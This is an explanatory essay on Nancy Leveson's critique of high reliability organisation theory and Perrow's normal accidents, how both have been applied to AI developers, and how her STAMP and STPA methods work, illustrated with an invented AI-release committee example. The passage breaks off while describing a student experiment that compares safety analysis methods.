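# Leveson's systems critique of high reliability theory and its use in AI safety

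## Normal accidents, high reliability organisations and the comparison with AI labs

High reliability theory is a body of research on organisations that run hazardous technology for long periods with very few serious accidents. A group at the University of California, Berkeley, began the research in the mid-1980s and called these organisations high reliability organisations, or HROs. The group was responding to the sociologist Charles Perrow, whose normal accident theory holds that accidents are inevitable in systems that are both interactively complex and tightly coupled. In 2009 Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and three co-authors criticised both Perrow and the HRO researchers in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*. They argued that the HRO researchers confused reliability with safety, and they proposed a third approach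 from systems engineering, built on Leveson's accident model, STAMP. Some AI researchers have taken HROs as a model for the organisations that build and use AI.

Engineers distinguish between reliability, safety and hazards, which people mix up in everyday speech. Reliability is the probability that a component meets its specified requirements over time under given conditions. Safety is freedom from unacceptable losses. A hazard is a system state that, together with worst-case conditions in the environment, will lead to a loss.

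### Perrow's argument from Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979 a reactor at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania lost its cooling, and more than half of its core melted. According to the Ohio University course text *Book Review*, the sequence began when perhaps a cup of water leaked from a seal and probably set off a false signal. Two pumps stopped in the secondary cooling system, which carries heat away from the reactor's own water. Emergency pumps started as designed, but they pushed against valves that someone had closed during maintenance two days before, and a repair tag hid one of the two lights that might have shown this. Pressure in the reactor rose until a relief valve opened to let coolant out, then stuck open. A light on the control panel showed only that the valve had been sent the signal to close, so the operators had no reason to think it was open. All four failures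 occurred within the first thirteen seconds. Coolant drained away for 140 minutes, and about a third of it was lost.

The operators then cut back the emergency injection of water, as their training required, and made matters worse. Perrow, in *Accidents, Normal*, an encyclopedia entry on his theory, points out that three of the four failures had happened before, and that the staff could easily have dealt with any one of them alone but could not cope with the combination.

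Perrow drew two properties of systems from this, interactive complexity and coupling. A system is interactively complex when failures in separate parts can combine in ways that its designers did not foresee and its operators cannot at first understand. Perrow calls the opposite kind of system linear. An assembly line is linear because a breakdown in the middle does not interact unexpectedly with one near the end. A chemical plant that uses waste heat from one stage to warm another has far more scope for unexpected interactions. Coupling is the degree to which the behaviour of one part affects the others, and how little slack there is between them. A dam is linear but tightly coupled, since nobody can isolate a failure once it starts. A university is complex but loosely coupled, since a department can replace an absent teacher or put off a decision. Perrow worried about systems that are both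 complex and tightly coupled, because damage can spread before the operators understand what is wrong.

"Normal" in this theory means built into the system, and Perrow expected such accidents to be rare. He distinguished them from the much more common accidents in which a component fails and which better management could have prevented. He did not count Chernobyl, Bhopal or the loss of the space shuttle Challenger as system accidents, because in each case people made large and avoidable mistakes.

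The usual engineering remedy is redundancy, a second component that takes over when the first fails. Perrow doubted that it would help much, since every backup is one more part that can fail, interact with the rest and hide what is going on. At Three Mile Island, one of the four failures was in a newly installed safety device. Leveson and colleagues agree with him on this point and add the case of Challenger. The shuttle's joints had two rubber seals, and the failure of the first led to the failure of the second. The spare seal had also helped persuade managers that a launch in cold weather would be safe.

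Perrow also argued that systems that are both complex and tightly coupled are hard to manage. Tight coupling requires central control, because events move fast and only the top of the organisation has the whole picture, but complexity requires decentralised control, because only the people close to the equipment can make sense of an odd combination of small faults. He thought it hard, perhaps impossible, for one organisation to do both, and concluded that society should abandon some systems with catastrophic potential, shrink them, or redesign them to be simpler and less tightly coupled.

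### The Berkeley studies

The Berkeley group took that argument seriously and was puzzled by the exceptions. Its founders were Todd La Porte, a political scientist who had flown attack aircraft for the US Marines; Gene Rochlin, a physicist by training; and Karlene Roberts, a scholar of organisational behaviour. The psychologist Karl Weick soon joined them. According to Bourrier (2011), in *The legacy of the theory of high reliability organizations*, the group concluded from the existing literature that organisations in such conditions were bound to fail sooner or later, then noticed that some were doing far better than expected.

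They chose the peacetime flight operations of two nuclear-powered aircraft carriers, the US air traffic control system, and the Californian utility Pacific Gas and Electric. Bourrier lists the utility's grid operations and power generation departments as the original case and its Diablo Canyon nuclear plant as a later addition, but Roberts, in *Advancing Organizational Reliability*, names Diablo Canyon among the first three cases.

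In work close to anthropology, a team of three senior researchers went to sea for five to ten days at a time over three years. One might work on the flight deck while another watched the bridge and a third learned from the tower how to launch and recover aircraft. Roberts recalls that formal interviews and questionnaires were of little use because they work only if the researcher already knows roughly what is going on. The team's observations partly answered Perrow's dilemma about control. The hierarchy made decisions in routine operations, but in emergencies or at high tempo, decisions moved to whoever had the relevant knowledge. The team also found a good deal of redundancy, which it counted as a strength. Carriers ran a "buddy system" in which a second crew member observed the work of the first, and used twenty different communication devices.

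The researchers picked these organisations because they were already doing well. Roberts concedes that most work in the field still "selects on the dependent variable", which means choosing cases by the outcome one wants to explain. Researchers can learn from such a sample how successful organisations work, but not whether their habits produced the success, since organisations that failed may have had the same habits. The group also did not set out to give advice. Rochlin wrote that "making things work better was not the reason for our being there".

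Advice came later, mostly from Weick. In 1999 he, Kathleen Sutcliffe and David Obstfeld summarised the findings as five hallmarks, and Weick (2007), in *Managing the Unexpected*, explains them to managers through a case where they were largely missing. In May 2000 a crew lit a planned fire on 300 acres at Cerro Grande in New Mexico to clear dead wood. The fire escaped, destroyed 235 homes and caused a billion dollars in damage.

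The first hallmark, preoccupation with failure, means treating every small lapse as a possible symptom of something larger. At Cerro Grande, the inner edge of the first burned strip would not go out, and the burn boss in charge had to send an exhausted crew down the mountain at midnight. Nobody responded forcefully to either sign. The second, reluctance to simplify, means distrusting tidy categories. The burn boss had rated the fire's difficulty as low to moderate, using an incorrect scale posted on the internet. The correct scale would have rated it moderate to high, and he was not qualified to run a high-complexity burn. The third, sensitivity to operations, means attending to what people on the front line are facing. The burn boss asked for a fresh crew to stop the fire escaping, but the regional dispatcher refused to release one until it had officially escaped. The fourth, commitment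 to resilience, means keeping enough in reserve to recover from errors that nobody prevented. By the time relief came, the remaining firefighters had been working for close to thirty hours.

The fifth hallmark is deference to expertise, which means that the person who knows most about the problem makes the decision, whatever their rank. The dispatcher deferred to authority instead when the burn boss first rang for help at three in the morning, choosing to wait for a supervisor who came in at seven. Leveson and colleagues misprint this hallmark as "deference to experience", which is a different idea. Weick warns that experience does not guarantee expertise, because people often repeat the same experience without learning much from it.

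### Why the debate stalled

The political scientist Scott Sagan made the two schools into rival theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). He tested both against close calls with American nuclear weapons, which he reconstructed from formerly classified archives. *A Limit to Safety* (Borrie, 2014), a paper for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, reprints Sagan's table comparing them. According to high reliability theory, redundancy makes a reliable system out of unreliable parts, and organisations learn from their mistakes. According to normal accidents theory, redundancy often causes accidents, and organisations cover up their mistakes and rewrite history.

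Borrie also describes incidents of this kind. In 1961 a B-52 bomber jettisoned two four-megaton bombs over North Carolina, and one began its detonation sequence. A single low-voltage switch stopped it after all the other safety systems had failed. In June 1980 a faulty computer chip made American air defence computers report a massive Soviet missile attack, and staff took some time to establish that it was a false alarm.

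Sagan thought this history favoured Perrow, and argued that those who believe nuclear weapons can be managed safely for ever should have to prove it. Leveson and colleagues admire the research but deny that it settles anything. The same history can be read as evidence of luck or, since no bomb went off, of a well-defended system. Both readings are possible because each theory can accommodate the facts that seem to count against it. Perrow says normal accidents are rare, so decades without one do not refute him. Weick says the mark of an HRO is that errors do not disable it, so a near miss that somebody caught can even count in the organisation's favour. Neither side said how many near misses, or how many years without an accident, would change its mind.

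The participants disagreed about whether they were in a contest. Bourrier reports that La Porte regarded the HRO work as a follow-up to Perrow's. Perrow, however, suspected the Berkeley researchers of having grown too close to the people they studied.

Leveson and colleagues argue that part of the problem lies in Perrow's categories. He charts whole industries by complexity and coupling, although two plants in the same industry may differ widely in design and engineers can usually choose how much coupling to build in. The chart also does not match the accident records. Nuclear weapons and aircraft are in its most dangerous corner, yet no nuclear weapon has ever detonated by accident and airliners seldom crash, while mining, which is low on the chart, has always been dangerous. Perrow admitted in a footnote that he might have inferred an industry's coupling from how often it had accidents,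 which would make the argument circular. He also overlooked ways of making a system safer without adding complexity, such as removing the hazard altogether. Leveson and colleagues argue that the same loose definitions undermine the HRO reply. Air traffic control is safe because its designers made it loosely coupled, with separate sectors and wide spacing between aircraft, so it is not an example of a tightly coupled system that operates safely.

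Leveson and colleagues' comparison of accident rates is weaker than their charge of circularity. Perrow was predicting where system accidents would occur, and he attributed most accidents in mines and factories to ordinary component failure, so a high death toll in mining does not contradict his prediction. They also object that he rated chemical plants low, under manufacturing, even though the plants are dangerous, but he lists chemical plants by name among the complex and tightly coupled systems. The charge of circularity is harder to answer, because the chart can't be used to predict accidents unless somebody measures complexity and coupling separately from the accident record. Perrow could point to one study that had done this, Wolf and Berniker's 1999 study of the petroleum industry, and he reports that it supported him.

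### From aircraft carriers to AI

HRO theory had meanwhile become popular well outside its original cases. Hospitals took it up, and by 2011 Bourrier was describing the name as a marketing label that companies sought for their image. The original definition was much narrower, covering organisations that society does not allow to fail and that cannot learn by trial and error because the first error may leave no chance to try again.

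The computer scientist Thomas Dietterich brought the idea to AI in a short note. Dietterich (2018), in *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations*, starts from the observation that powerful technology magnifies human mistakes, and argues that in high-risk uses the people and the AI system together must function as an HRO. The AI should therefore share in the five hallmarks. It should watch its own behaviour, and that of its human colleagues, for anomalies and near misses. It should combine several different models, so that no single model's error is decisive, and it should know enough about who is expert in what to send a problem to the right person. (Dietterich works from the 1999 list, where the fifth hallmark still has its older name, "under-specification of structures".)

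Dietterich also concludes from the theory that nobody should deploy AI where the surrounding organisation cannot achieve high reliability. His example is face recognition. Over 15 deployments at public events, the South Wales police found 234 people with outstanding warrants and had 2,451 false alarms, so about 91 per cent of the alarms were wrong. A police force can cope with that if staff check every alarm carefully, but an officer with a body camera, facing someone who may be armed, cannot. His last and more adventurous proposal is that AI systems should monitor the human team for faults such as complacency and overconfidence, and should have the power to halt operations when they find them.

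All this is argument by analogy, and the note contains no study of an organisation that had tried HRO practices with AI. The nearest thing to a precedent is second-hand. In his book *Army of None*, Paul Scharre reports that the US Navy adopted HRO practices on its Aegis cruisers, which carry an autonomous defence system, after one of them, the Vincennes, shot down an Iranian airliner.

In a 2023 survey of how AI could cause a catastrophe, a group of AI safety researchers extended the advice from organisations that use AI to companies that develop it. They accepted Perrow's point that accidents in complex systems are hard to avoid, and aimed to keep accidents from growing into catastrophes. Their methods came largely from HROs. They recommended that developers study every anomaly and near miss, rehearse their response to surprises, and look for new kinds of failure before they occur. Their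 practical recommendations include outside "red teams" that attack a system to find its flaws, a chief risk officer, and an internal audit team that reports to the board. Their design principles include both loose coupling, which Perrow wanted, and redundancy, which he distrusted.

The same researchers wrote that HRO practices are "not a panacea" and that AI companies would have to go beyond them. They pointed out that deep learning systems are not highly reliable even as components, and that the people who build them do not fully understand how they work. A nuclear reactor, by contrast, relies on well-understood physics, and its builders test the components to extremes.

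## Leveson's case against high reliability theory

The researchers who recommended HRO practices to AI companies worried that deep learning systems are unreliable components. Leveson and colleagues argue instead that a system can be unsafe even if every component and every employee is perfectly reliable. They also argue that the well-known HROs worked under unusually favourable conditions, so other organisations may benefit much less from copying their practices.

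### Reliable parts in unsafe systems

Engineers judge reliability by whether a system meets its specification and safety by whether it causes losses, so a system can have one without the other. HRO researchers write of a "culture of reliability" and, according to Leveson and colleagues, assume that accidents won't happen if each person and each part performs reliably. If that assumption is false, an organisation could follow their advice and make all its people and parts more reliable without becoming any safer.

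The main example is the Mars Polar Lander, a NASA spacecraft lost in 1999. As it descended, its legs unfolded and the movement produced spurious signals in a sensor. This noise was normal and expected, but the software engineers had understood such signals to mean that the craft had landed. The software therefore shut down the descent engines while the lander was still in the air, and it crashed. The legs, software and engines had all met their specifications. The designers had missed an interaction between the legs and the software, so making either more reliable would not have prevented the crash.

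The lander example is limited because the lander also failed in its mission, so as a whole it was neither safe nor reliable. Leveson and colleagues use chemical plants to show that a whole system can have one property without the other. One plant dependably produces chemicals but poisons the people around it, so it is reliable but unsafe. Another is safe because it is never built, which also makes it completely unreliable as a producer of chemicals.

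A chemical plant's mission is to make chemicals, and avoiding harm to its neighbours is a constraint on how it does so. The surest way to satisfy the constraint is to give up the mission by not building the plant. Pressure to deliver the mission reliably can therefore work against safety. An aircraft carrier could reduce its accidents by landing aircraft more slowly, in perfect weather, with only its most experienced pilots, but it would then train hardly anyone for combat.

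If a specification covered everything needed to avoid unacceptable losses, meeting it would amount to being safe. But nobody can write such a specification for a component in isolation, because the losses depend on what surrounds the component. In *Safety-III*, a later paper on health care, Leveson gives the example of firing a gun in an empty desert and then in a crowded shopping mall. The gun is equally reliable in both places. Designers also cannot specify protection against an interaction that has not occurred to them. These limits are a problem for a defence that supporters of HRO theory could offer, which is that a plant that poisons its neighbours is not reliable because any sensible specification would forbid it.

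Decisions can combine in the same way. The Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen analysed the 1987 capsizing of a ferry off Zeebrugge, Belgium. Different people had made decisions about the ship's design, the harbour's design, cargo, passengers, the timetable and the ship's operation, without knowing how their choices would interact. Each decision may have been reasonable given what that person could see.

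### What redundancy can and cannot do

The confusion matters most in practice when an organisation pays for backups. HRO researchers admired the redundancy on aircraft carriers, where at least three people control the setting of the arresting gear, the equipment that stops an aircraft as it lands. If one makes a mistake, another can catch it. Leveson and colleagues accept that this kind of redundancy works, but they object that it protects only against random failures of separate components, and many accidents in complex systems have other causes.

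An example with invented numbers shows how much this can matter. Suppose a plant's automatic shut-off channel fails on 1 demand in 100, where a demand is any occasion when the plant needs to shut down. If the plant adds a second channel with the same failure rate, and the two fail independently, both fail together on only 1 demand in 10,000. Now suppose that 1 demand in 200 is of a kind that neither channel was specified to detect. On those occasions both channels work as specified, but the plant keeps running. This adds 50 missed shutdowns in every 10,000 demands, however many such channels the plant has.

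| Number of channels | Missed shutdowns per 10,000 demands, complete specification | Missed shutdowns per 10,000 demands, 1 demand in 200 outside the specification |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | about 150 |
| 2 | 1 | about 51 |
| 3 | 0.01 | about 50 |

The second channel is worth having in either case, but the third adds almost nothing once the specification has a gap. Keeping two channels and halving the gap would reduce the figure from 51 to about 26.

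Even this calculation overstates the benefit of redundancy, because it assumes that the channels fail independently. In *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, a companion to the 2009 paper, Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) describe a Lockheed L-1011 airliner that lost oil pressure in all three engines after leaving Miami because mechanics had left the sealing rings off every engine's oil plugs. A safety device can also start an accident. In 1966, a piece of zirconium fitted inside the Fermi demonstration reactor in Michigan as an extra precaution broke off and blocked the coolant, and the core partly melted.

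Redundancy helps least with software. According to Dulac and colleagues, most software-related accidents stem from misunderstanding what the software was supposed to do, and a backup built to the same mistaken requirements will repeat the mistake. Leveson and colleagues rank redundancy among the least effective and most expensive ways to design for safety. They prefer removing the hazard or making the error difficult to commit, for instance by shaping connectors so that nobody can plug in the wrong wire.

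They also think this explains why Perrow and the HRO researchers disagreed about redundancy. Perrow was thinking of design errors in complex, tightly coupled systems, where a spare part does little good and may do harm. The HRO researchers had watched people catch individual slips in loosely coupled systems. Haavik, Antonsen and colleagues (2019), in *HRO and RE*, a comparison of HRO theory with the newer school of resilience engineering, suggest that this may be one reason the older debate ended in deadlock.

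Dekker, Zimmermann and Woods (2022), in *High-reliability organizations invest in resilience*, draw on work by the safety researcher René Amalberti to argue that reliability still brings large gains in moderately safe activities such as chemical production and charter flying. There, much the same errors cause near misses and accidents, so reducing those errors improves safety. Reliability brings no further gains in systems that are already very safe, such as scheduled airlines, where accidents now tend to come from combinations of normal events.

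### What HRO researchers mean by "reliability"

Leveson and colleagues use "reliability" in its engineering sense, but the HRO researchers mostly did not. The Berkeley group set out to study organisations with "extremely high levels of reliable and safe operations". Under Roberts's test, an organisation counted as an HRO if it could have failed catastrophically tens of thousands of times but had not. Leveson and colleagues themselves say that the researchers identified HROs by their good safety records. A reliable organisation in this sense consistently avoids catastrophe, which is close to what an engineer would call safe.

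Dulac and colleagues object that Roberts's test is far too easy to pass. A hazardous activity could go wrong at almost any second of the day, so an organisation might have an accident every day and still count as highly reliable. They want the test to use accident rates for a given activity over a common period. Dekker and colleagues report that the HRO researchers did use relative measures, such as collisions per aircraft movement and power cuts per hour of service, so the objection is a fairer criticism of Roberts's wording than of the research.

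HRO researchers also describe people who give up reliable service to stay safe. Schulman (2021), a political scientist who has studied HROs for decades, writes that nuclear operators will shut down a reactor, and pilots will refuse to fly, when they believe conditions are unsafe. Todd La Porte and Paula Consolini (1991) treated performance and safety as two goals that leaders had to prioritise together. Weick went furthest from the engineering definition. He thought people in a reliable organisation pay attention in a consistent way but adapt their actions to the circumstances, which may mean departing from the written procedure.

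The dispute is therefore partly about words. Both sides approve of an operator who prevents an accident by breaking a rule, but HRO researchers call that behaviour reliable, while Dulac and colleagues call it "unreliable but safe". Dulac and colleagues also say that aircraft carriers have a very strong safety culture and that other organisations should copy much of it, but they object to calling it reliability.

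The name "high reliability" can still do harm, because a manager who took it literally might buy more backups and insist on stricter compliance, neither of which would have saved the Mars Polar Lander. Dekker and colleagues, who admire the HRO research, concede that the label "grew increasingly at odds with the findings".

Two parts of the criticism still hold once the terms are defined. The first is the limit on redundancy, which follows from the arithmetic under any definition of reliability. The second concerns harms that the organisation does not set out to prevent. Schulman says that HROs concentrate on a short list of dreaded events, which may leave out other harms. Nuclear plant managers have not focused on what finally happens to spent fuel, and a dependable air transport system may add to climate change. These are real but milder examples of the same problem as the chemical plant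 that poisons its neighbours.

HROs do look for gaps in their specifications. Schulman reports that people in planning meetings ask what they are assuming and what would happen if they were wrong. After revising a procedure, one maintenance manager at a nuclear plant told supervisors not to let their crews believe that the planners had thought of everything. A question about assumptions might have saved the lander if someone who knew about the noise from the legs had put it to someone who knew the software. Dulac and colleagues regard this imaginative exercise as a looser version of the hazard analysis that engineers do. They add that some serious accidents followed when people relied on the looser version, but they name none.

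### Who should decide in an emergency

Leveson and colleagues doubt that front-line workers always know enough to make the decisions that HROs hand them in a crisis. Operators who ignored procedures have sometimes prevented accidents but have often caused them, and usually people can tell which only in hindsight. Following procedures doesn't guarantee safety either, as the accident at Three Mile Island showed.

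The favourite HRO example is the aircraft carrier's flight deck, where even the lowest-ranking sailor can abort a landing. Leveson and colleagues point out that this power is limited, because the sailor can abort a landing but not order one. Aborting is almost always safe, since the ship usually operates in nearly empty airspace and the aircraft can go round again, so the sailor does not need to know what is happening elsewhere.

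A pilot approaching a busy airport can also abandon a landing and go round. This is clearly the right decision if there is an obstacle on the runway. But some aircraft going round have come too close to others taking off from a crossing runway. In these near misses, neither the pilot nor the controller had enough information about the whole system to prevent the conflict. Leveson and colleagues still want pilots to be free to go round, and would make it safe by changing the take-off and landing procedures, moving traffic elsewhere or building new runways.

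This is a good argument against giving power to whoever is nearest the problem, but HRO theory does not quite recommend that. Dekker and colleagues describe HROs as constantly using several channels of communication, so that the people making local decisions share a "big picture" of the operation. Weick wrote in 1987 that members of an HRO train to respond to crises in a uniform way, which Leveson and colleagues also recommend. The remaining disagreement is about cases like the go-around, where people have only seconds to act and cannot get the information they need by talking. In those cases, the safety of front-line authority is limited by the options that designers have left open.

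### Whether the practices transfer

Leveson and colleagues object that cases chosen for their good safety records cannot show which habits produced those records. The theory rests on the past success of organisations that Weick admired, even though people in those organisations refuse to treat past success as proof of competence. Leveson similarly argues in *Safety-III* that a long run without losses shows only that a practice has been safe in the conditions met so far.

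Leveson and colleagues offer another explanation for the good safety records. The organisations understood their technology almost completely, and it changed slowly. Designers had left plenty of slack between the parts of their systems, and safety seldom had to compete with other goals. An organisation without these advantages might adopt every HRO practice and see little benefit.

Dulac and colleagues can cite the HRO researchers' own account of technical knowledge against them. La Porte and Consolini wrote that HROs make decisions with "nearly full knowledge of the technical aspects of operations" and have relatively stable technical processes. Dulac and colleagues contrast this with the space shuttle, which had more than 4,000 components whose failure could destroy it, including those with a backup, and more than 3,000 waivers that allowed it to fly with unresolved problems. Foam had been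 breaking off its external fuel tank for two decades, and NASA still did not fully understand why.

Carriers, by contrast, had undergone only a few major changes in nearly 75 years, such as jet aircraft, the angled deck and the steam catapult. American air traffic control had hardly changed in 30 years, mainly because attempts to modernise it had failed. That stability probably helped safety, but a company that competes on new products cannot choose to remain so stable.

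The argument about competing goals relies on the researchers having observed carriers in peacetime, when a carrier can postpone flights in bad weather with little consequence. In war it has to launch them. At NASA, managers said that safety came first while employees' screensavers counted down the seconds to a space station deadline. Dulac and colleagues suggest that carriers also become less safe under the stress of combat, but they could find no statistics comparing peace with war. Instead they cite two incidents, one of which involved a cruiser, the Vincennes, shooting down an Iranian airliner.

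Leveson and colleagues found only one organisation that had clearly succeeded in putting safety above everything else. This was SUBSAFE, a US Navy programme that keeps submarines from flooding and makes sure they can recover if they do. In 45 years, the Navy had lost no submarine in the programme to hull failure. Leveson and colleagues call this an astounding success and explain why it would be hard to repeat. SUBSAFE deals with one kind of hazard, and a flooded submarine is useless for any mission, so safety and performance rarely conflict. The Navy also has no competitors, cannot go bankrupt and does not fail in public as NASA does. It has lost submarines to other dangers that SUBSAFE does not cover.

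The claim that peacetime carriers had no conflicting goals is too strong. In *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization*, Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts (1987) wrote that, of the activities they had studied, flying from carriers had the least stable environment and the greatest tension between safety and efficiency. Leveson and colleagues partly concede this when they say safer landing rules would interfere with training for combat. Dulac and colleagues add that carrier landings have a relatively high accident rate compared with many other dangerous activities. That rate is a problem both for anyone who holds up carriers as a model of safety and for critics who say carriers are safe because their task is easy to manage.

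The claim about knowledge holds up better. Rochlin and colleagues also wrote that nobody, on or off the ship, could know every task needed to keep its aircraft flying safely. But a crew can pool knowledge that no single member has, whereas the shuttle's engineers did not understand the foam even as a group.

### What HRO scholars now concede

Schulman gives the most developed answer on uncertainty. He argues that HROs need to recognise where their knowledge ends, not to have complete knowledge. They distinguish between doubts about their measurements, doubts about their models, and the suspicion that they have left something out, and they ask what errors each could lead to. When a nuclear operator says that the plant is "operating outside of analysis", that is reason enough to shut it down. Schulman also argues that deep uncertainty seldom causes major accidents. He says that in accidents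 from Three Mile Island to the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, somebody knew or could have known the relevant facts, but the facts did not reach the people who could act, or those people ignored them.

That last claim relies on hindsight, since investigators can nearly always find a warning once they know what to look for. The point about shutting down is stronger, but it applies only where stopping is safe and somebody will tolerate the lost service, as is the case for reactor operators and sailors on a flight deck.

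Two leading HRO scholars, Schulman and La Porte, largely agree with Leveson about the limits of transfer. Schulman says that HROs run mature technologies and are not research and development organisations, and that nobody should generalise his account of them to other settings. Public dread of a nuclear accident brings them money, strict regulation and permission to stop, while most companies face competitors and conflicting objectives. A research organisation can fail many times and still count as a success, whereas an HRO is "only as successful as the first failure" it may have in future. As early as 1996, La Porte warned that the features of HROs might be necessary for high reliability but not sufficient.

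*Providing social assistance and humanitarian relief* is bolder, extending the approach to aid work in conflict areas and arguing that control-room professionals already produce reliable services from highly variable conditions. Schulman, whose earlier work the paper draws on, instead attributes the reliability of HROs to keeping such variation low. On commercial pressure, Dekker and colleagues recommend giving somebody the authority to say no and spending more on safety when it seems least affordable. This advice is sensible, but it isn't evidence that HRO practices will hold up under that pressure.

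Hopkins (2014), in *Issues in safety science*, concluded that it is impossible to identify real HROs on which to test or refine the theory. Researchers can still test whether particular practices help in ordinary organisations. *Reliability and validity of an innovative high performing healthcare system assessment tool* cites findings that hospitals which made more use of practices such as respectful interaction and "mindful organizing" had fewer medication errors and patient falls. This counts against the view that the practices work only on aircraft carriers and in control rooms. The finding is a correlation, though, and hospitals with good managers or enough nurses might both use the practices more and have fewer errors and falls.

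## How STAMP and STPA work, and the evidence for them

Leveson proposes working out, for each system separately, how it could become dangerous and who or what should prevent that, rather than copying the habits of successful organisations. Her accident model, STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), explains why accidents occur. STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis) uses the model to find hazards in advance.

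### Accidents as a problem of control

Investigators usually explain an accident as a chain of events. In *A new accident model for engineering safer systems*, Leveson (2004) objects that the choice of events is subjective. Her example is an American Airlines jet lost near Cali, Colombia, in 1995. The pilot asked for permission to use an approach called Rozo, then typed "R" into the flight computer instead of the full name. The computer used R for a radio beacon near Bogotá, and the aircraft turned towards mountains.

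One investigator could blame the pilot for not checking the new course. Another could blame the printed chart, which used R for Rozo when the computer did not, and a third could blame the airline for not warning crews about duplicate names. Each account fits the facts and would lead to a different remedy. Leveson wants investigators to keep looking after they find somebody to blame, until they have found all these factors, including those in management and regulation.

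In STAMP, safety is an emergent property, meaning it comes from how the parts of a system interact. It therefore depends on conditions that the whole system must satisfy, which Leveson calls safety constraints. For example, air traffic control must keep aircraft a minimum distance apart, and a high-power source must never be live while its access door is open. An accident happens when the system does not enforce a constraint. The cause may be a broken part or an interaction between parts that all work as specified, as with the Mars Polar Lander.

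The people, organisations and machines that enforce the constraints form a hierarchy called the safety control structure. Commands go down the hierarchy and feedback comes up. A company's managers, for instance, give a project its safety policy, standards and money, and receive status reports, risk assessments and incident reports. Aircraft manufacturers must also tell airlines what quality of maintenance they assumed when they judged the design safe, and airlines must tell manufacturers how the aircraft perform in service.

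Leveson and colleagues use "control" to mean anything that shapes behaviour, including rules, procedures, shared values and the design of equipment, as well as direct orders. A company that rewards engineers for reporting problems is exercising control in this sense.

Falzone and Sloss (2024), in *The Evolution of SRE at Google*, list four things that any controller needs, whether it is a person or a machine. They take the list from the cybernetics pioneer W. Ross Ashby:

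- a goal
- a way to act on the process
- a way to observe the state of the process
- a model of the process

The last of these is the process model, and many accidents happen because it is wrong. A health minister who has received no reports of bad water may believe a town's supply is clean. A space shuttle manager who saw falling foam as a maintenance issue underestimated the damage it could do. When two people control the same process, each may believe the other is dealing with a problem.

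A control structure that once worked can also decay. Before the 1984 gas leak at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal, India, cost cutting and political pressure had led the company to remove refrigeration, put off maintenance and reduce the workforce. Together, these decisions made the plant dangerous. A worker triggered the leak by leaving out a safety disk while washing out pipes, but Leveson argues that something else would otherwise have set off the disaster. Nobody can test that claim, but a similar leak the year before, with much milder consequences, makes it plausible. A STAMP analysis therefore covers the pressures that change an organisation over time as well as its current structure.

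### The four steps of STPA, with an invented example

In the following invented example, an AI lab has a committee that decides whether to release each new model to the public.

The first step of STPA is to define the losses that the people involved refuse to accept, and the hazards that could lead to them. One loss might be that a cyberattack disables a hospital's computers and patients die. A matching hazard is that the public can use a model that gives effective help with such attacks. This hazard can exist for months without a loss, because somebody must also want to attack a hospital, but STPA assumes worst-case conditions around the system. Reversing the hazard gives the safety constraint that the public must not have access to such a model.

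The second step is to draw the control structure. The lab's board sets the release policy, the committee applies it, and a deployment team puts approved models on the company's servers. The committee gets feedback from a test team before release and from staff who monitor the model's use afterwards.

In the third step, the analyst asks how each command in the diagram could lead to a hazard. A command can do so in four ways, which the table applies to "approve release". As Mylius (2025) explains in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, the analyst does not yet consider causes or existing safeguards.

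| How the command is unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| The committee withholds it | It does not approve a corrected version, so the public goes on using one that helps attackers |
| The committee gives it | It approves a version that helps attackers |
| The timing or order is wrong | It approves a version before engineers have switched on the filters that block dangerous requests |
| It lasts too long or ends too soon | It leaves an approval in force after users have found a way round the filters |

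In the first row, withholding approval leaves a dangerous model in use. This is easy to overlook because withholding approval looks like the safe choice, as aborting a landing is on an aircraft carrier.

The fourth step is to identify the scenarios that could produce each unsafe command or stop a safe one from taking effect. Falzone and Sloss give four places to look: the controller's own behaviour, its feedback, the route a command takes to the process, and the process itself. The committee might apply too lenient a standard or rely on a misleading test report. An order to withdraw a model might never reach the deployment team, or the servers might run a different version from the one the team chose.

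In the second row of the table, for example, the committee approves a version that helps attackers. Testers had found that an early version of the model refused to help with attacks. Engineers then trained it to refuse fewer harmless requests, which also made it more willing to answer dangerous ones. The test report named the model but not the version, so the committee assumed that the passing result applied to the new version and approved it.

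The testers reported accurately, and the committee followed its rule of approving only models that pass. But the committee's process model was wrong because its feedback described an earlier version. A second committee reading the same report would probably make the same mistake. The lab could instead put an exact version number on every report, cancel a model's test results whenever the model changes, and set its servers to reject any version without a current report.

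Google had an accident of this kind in 2021. Falzone and Sloss describe a program that monitored how much computing capacity each internal service used, and cut the allowance of any service that consistently used less than its share. The program received a figure that was too low for one critical service, so it calculated too small an allowance. The system delayed the cut for several weeks to give someone time to intervene, but it notified nobody. When the cut took effect, it caused a significant outage. Engineers had worked hard on the formula for adjusting allowances but understood less about the measurements that went into it.

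### How well the methods find problems

Leveson and colleagues support STAMP with a simulation of NASA's programme to return people to the Moon and go on to Mars, covering every level from Congress and the White House down to the engineering work. In the simulation, pressure to finish sooner shortened the programme by less than 2 per cent, because engineers had to redo more of their work. It also made the design much less safe, whereas attention to safety early on improved both the schedule and the budget. The managers who saw the results were surprised and found them persuasive. But the 2 per cent figure depends on the modellers' assumptions about how much extra work haste creates, and Leveson and colleagues do not check it against a completed project.

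Mylius reports that in Google's first trial of STPA, which used real software, two engineers working part-time for five months found defects whose earlier discovery "would likely have prevented at least 4 major incidents". That would be an excellent result for so little work, but it is a judgement about what would have happened, and Mylius does not say what the same engineers would have found with an ordinary review. Falzone wrote Google's report on the trial with John Thomas, who had also written the *STPA Handbook* with Leveson. Falzone and Sloss later reported that further analyses had taken some weeks of engineers' time each and had found hundreds of scenarios, which Google could deal with before they caused outages, but they do not estimate how many would ever have occurred.

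A fair test of safety analysis methods has people use different ones on the same system. *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques* (Abdulkhaleq and Wagner, 2015) compared STPA with two older methods, failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) and fault tree analysis. In FMEA, analysts take each component in turn and work out how it could fail and what would follow. In fault tree analysis, they start from an accident and work back to the combinations of events that could cause it.

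Abdulkhaleq and Wagner divided 21 students at the University of Stuttgart into three groups of seven. Each group used all three methods, applying each one to a different system: a train's door controls, a car's anti-lock brakes, and a device that warns pilots of possible collisions. The students had to write safety requirements for the software.

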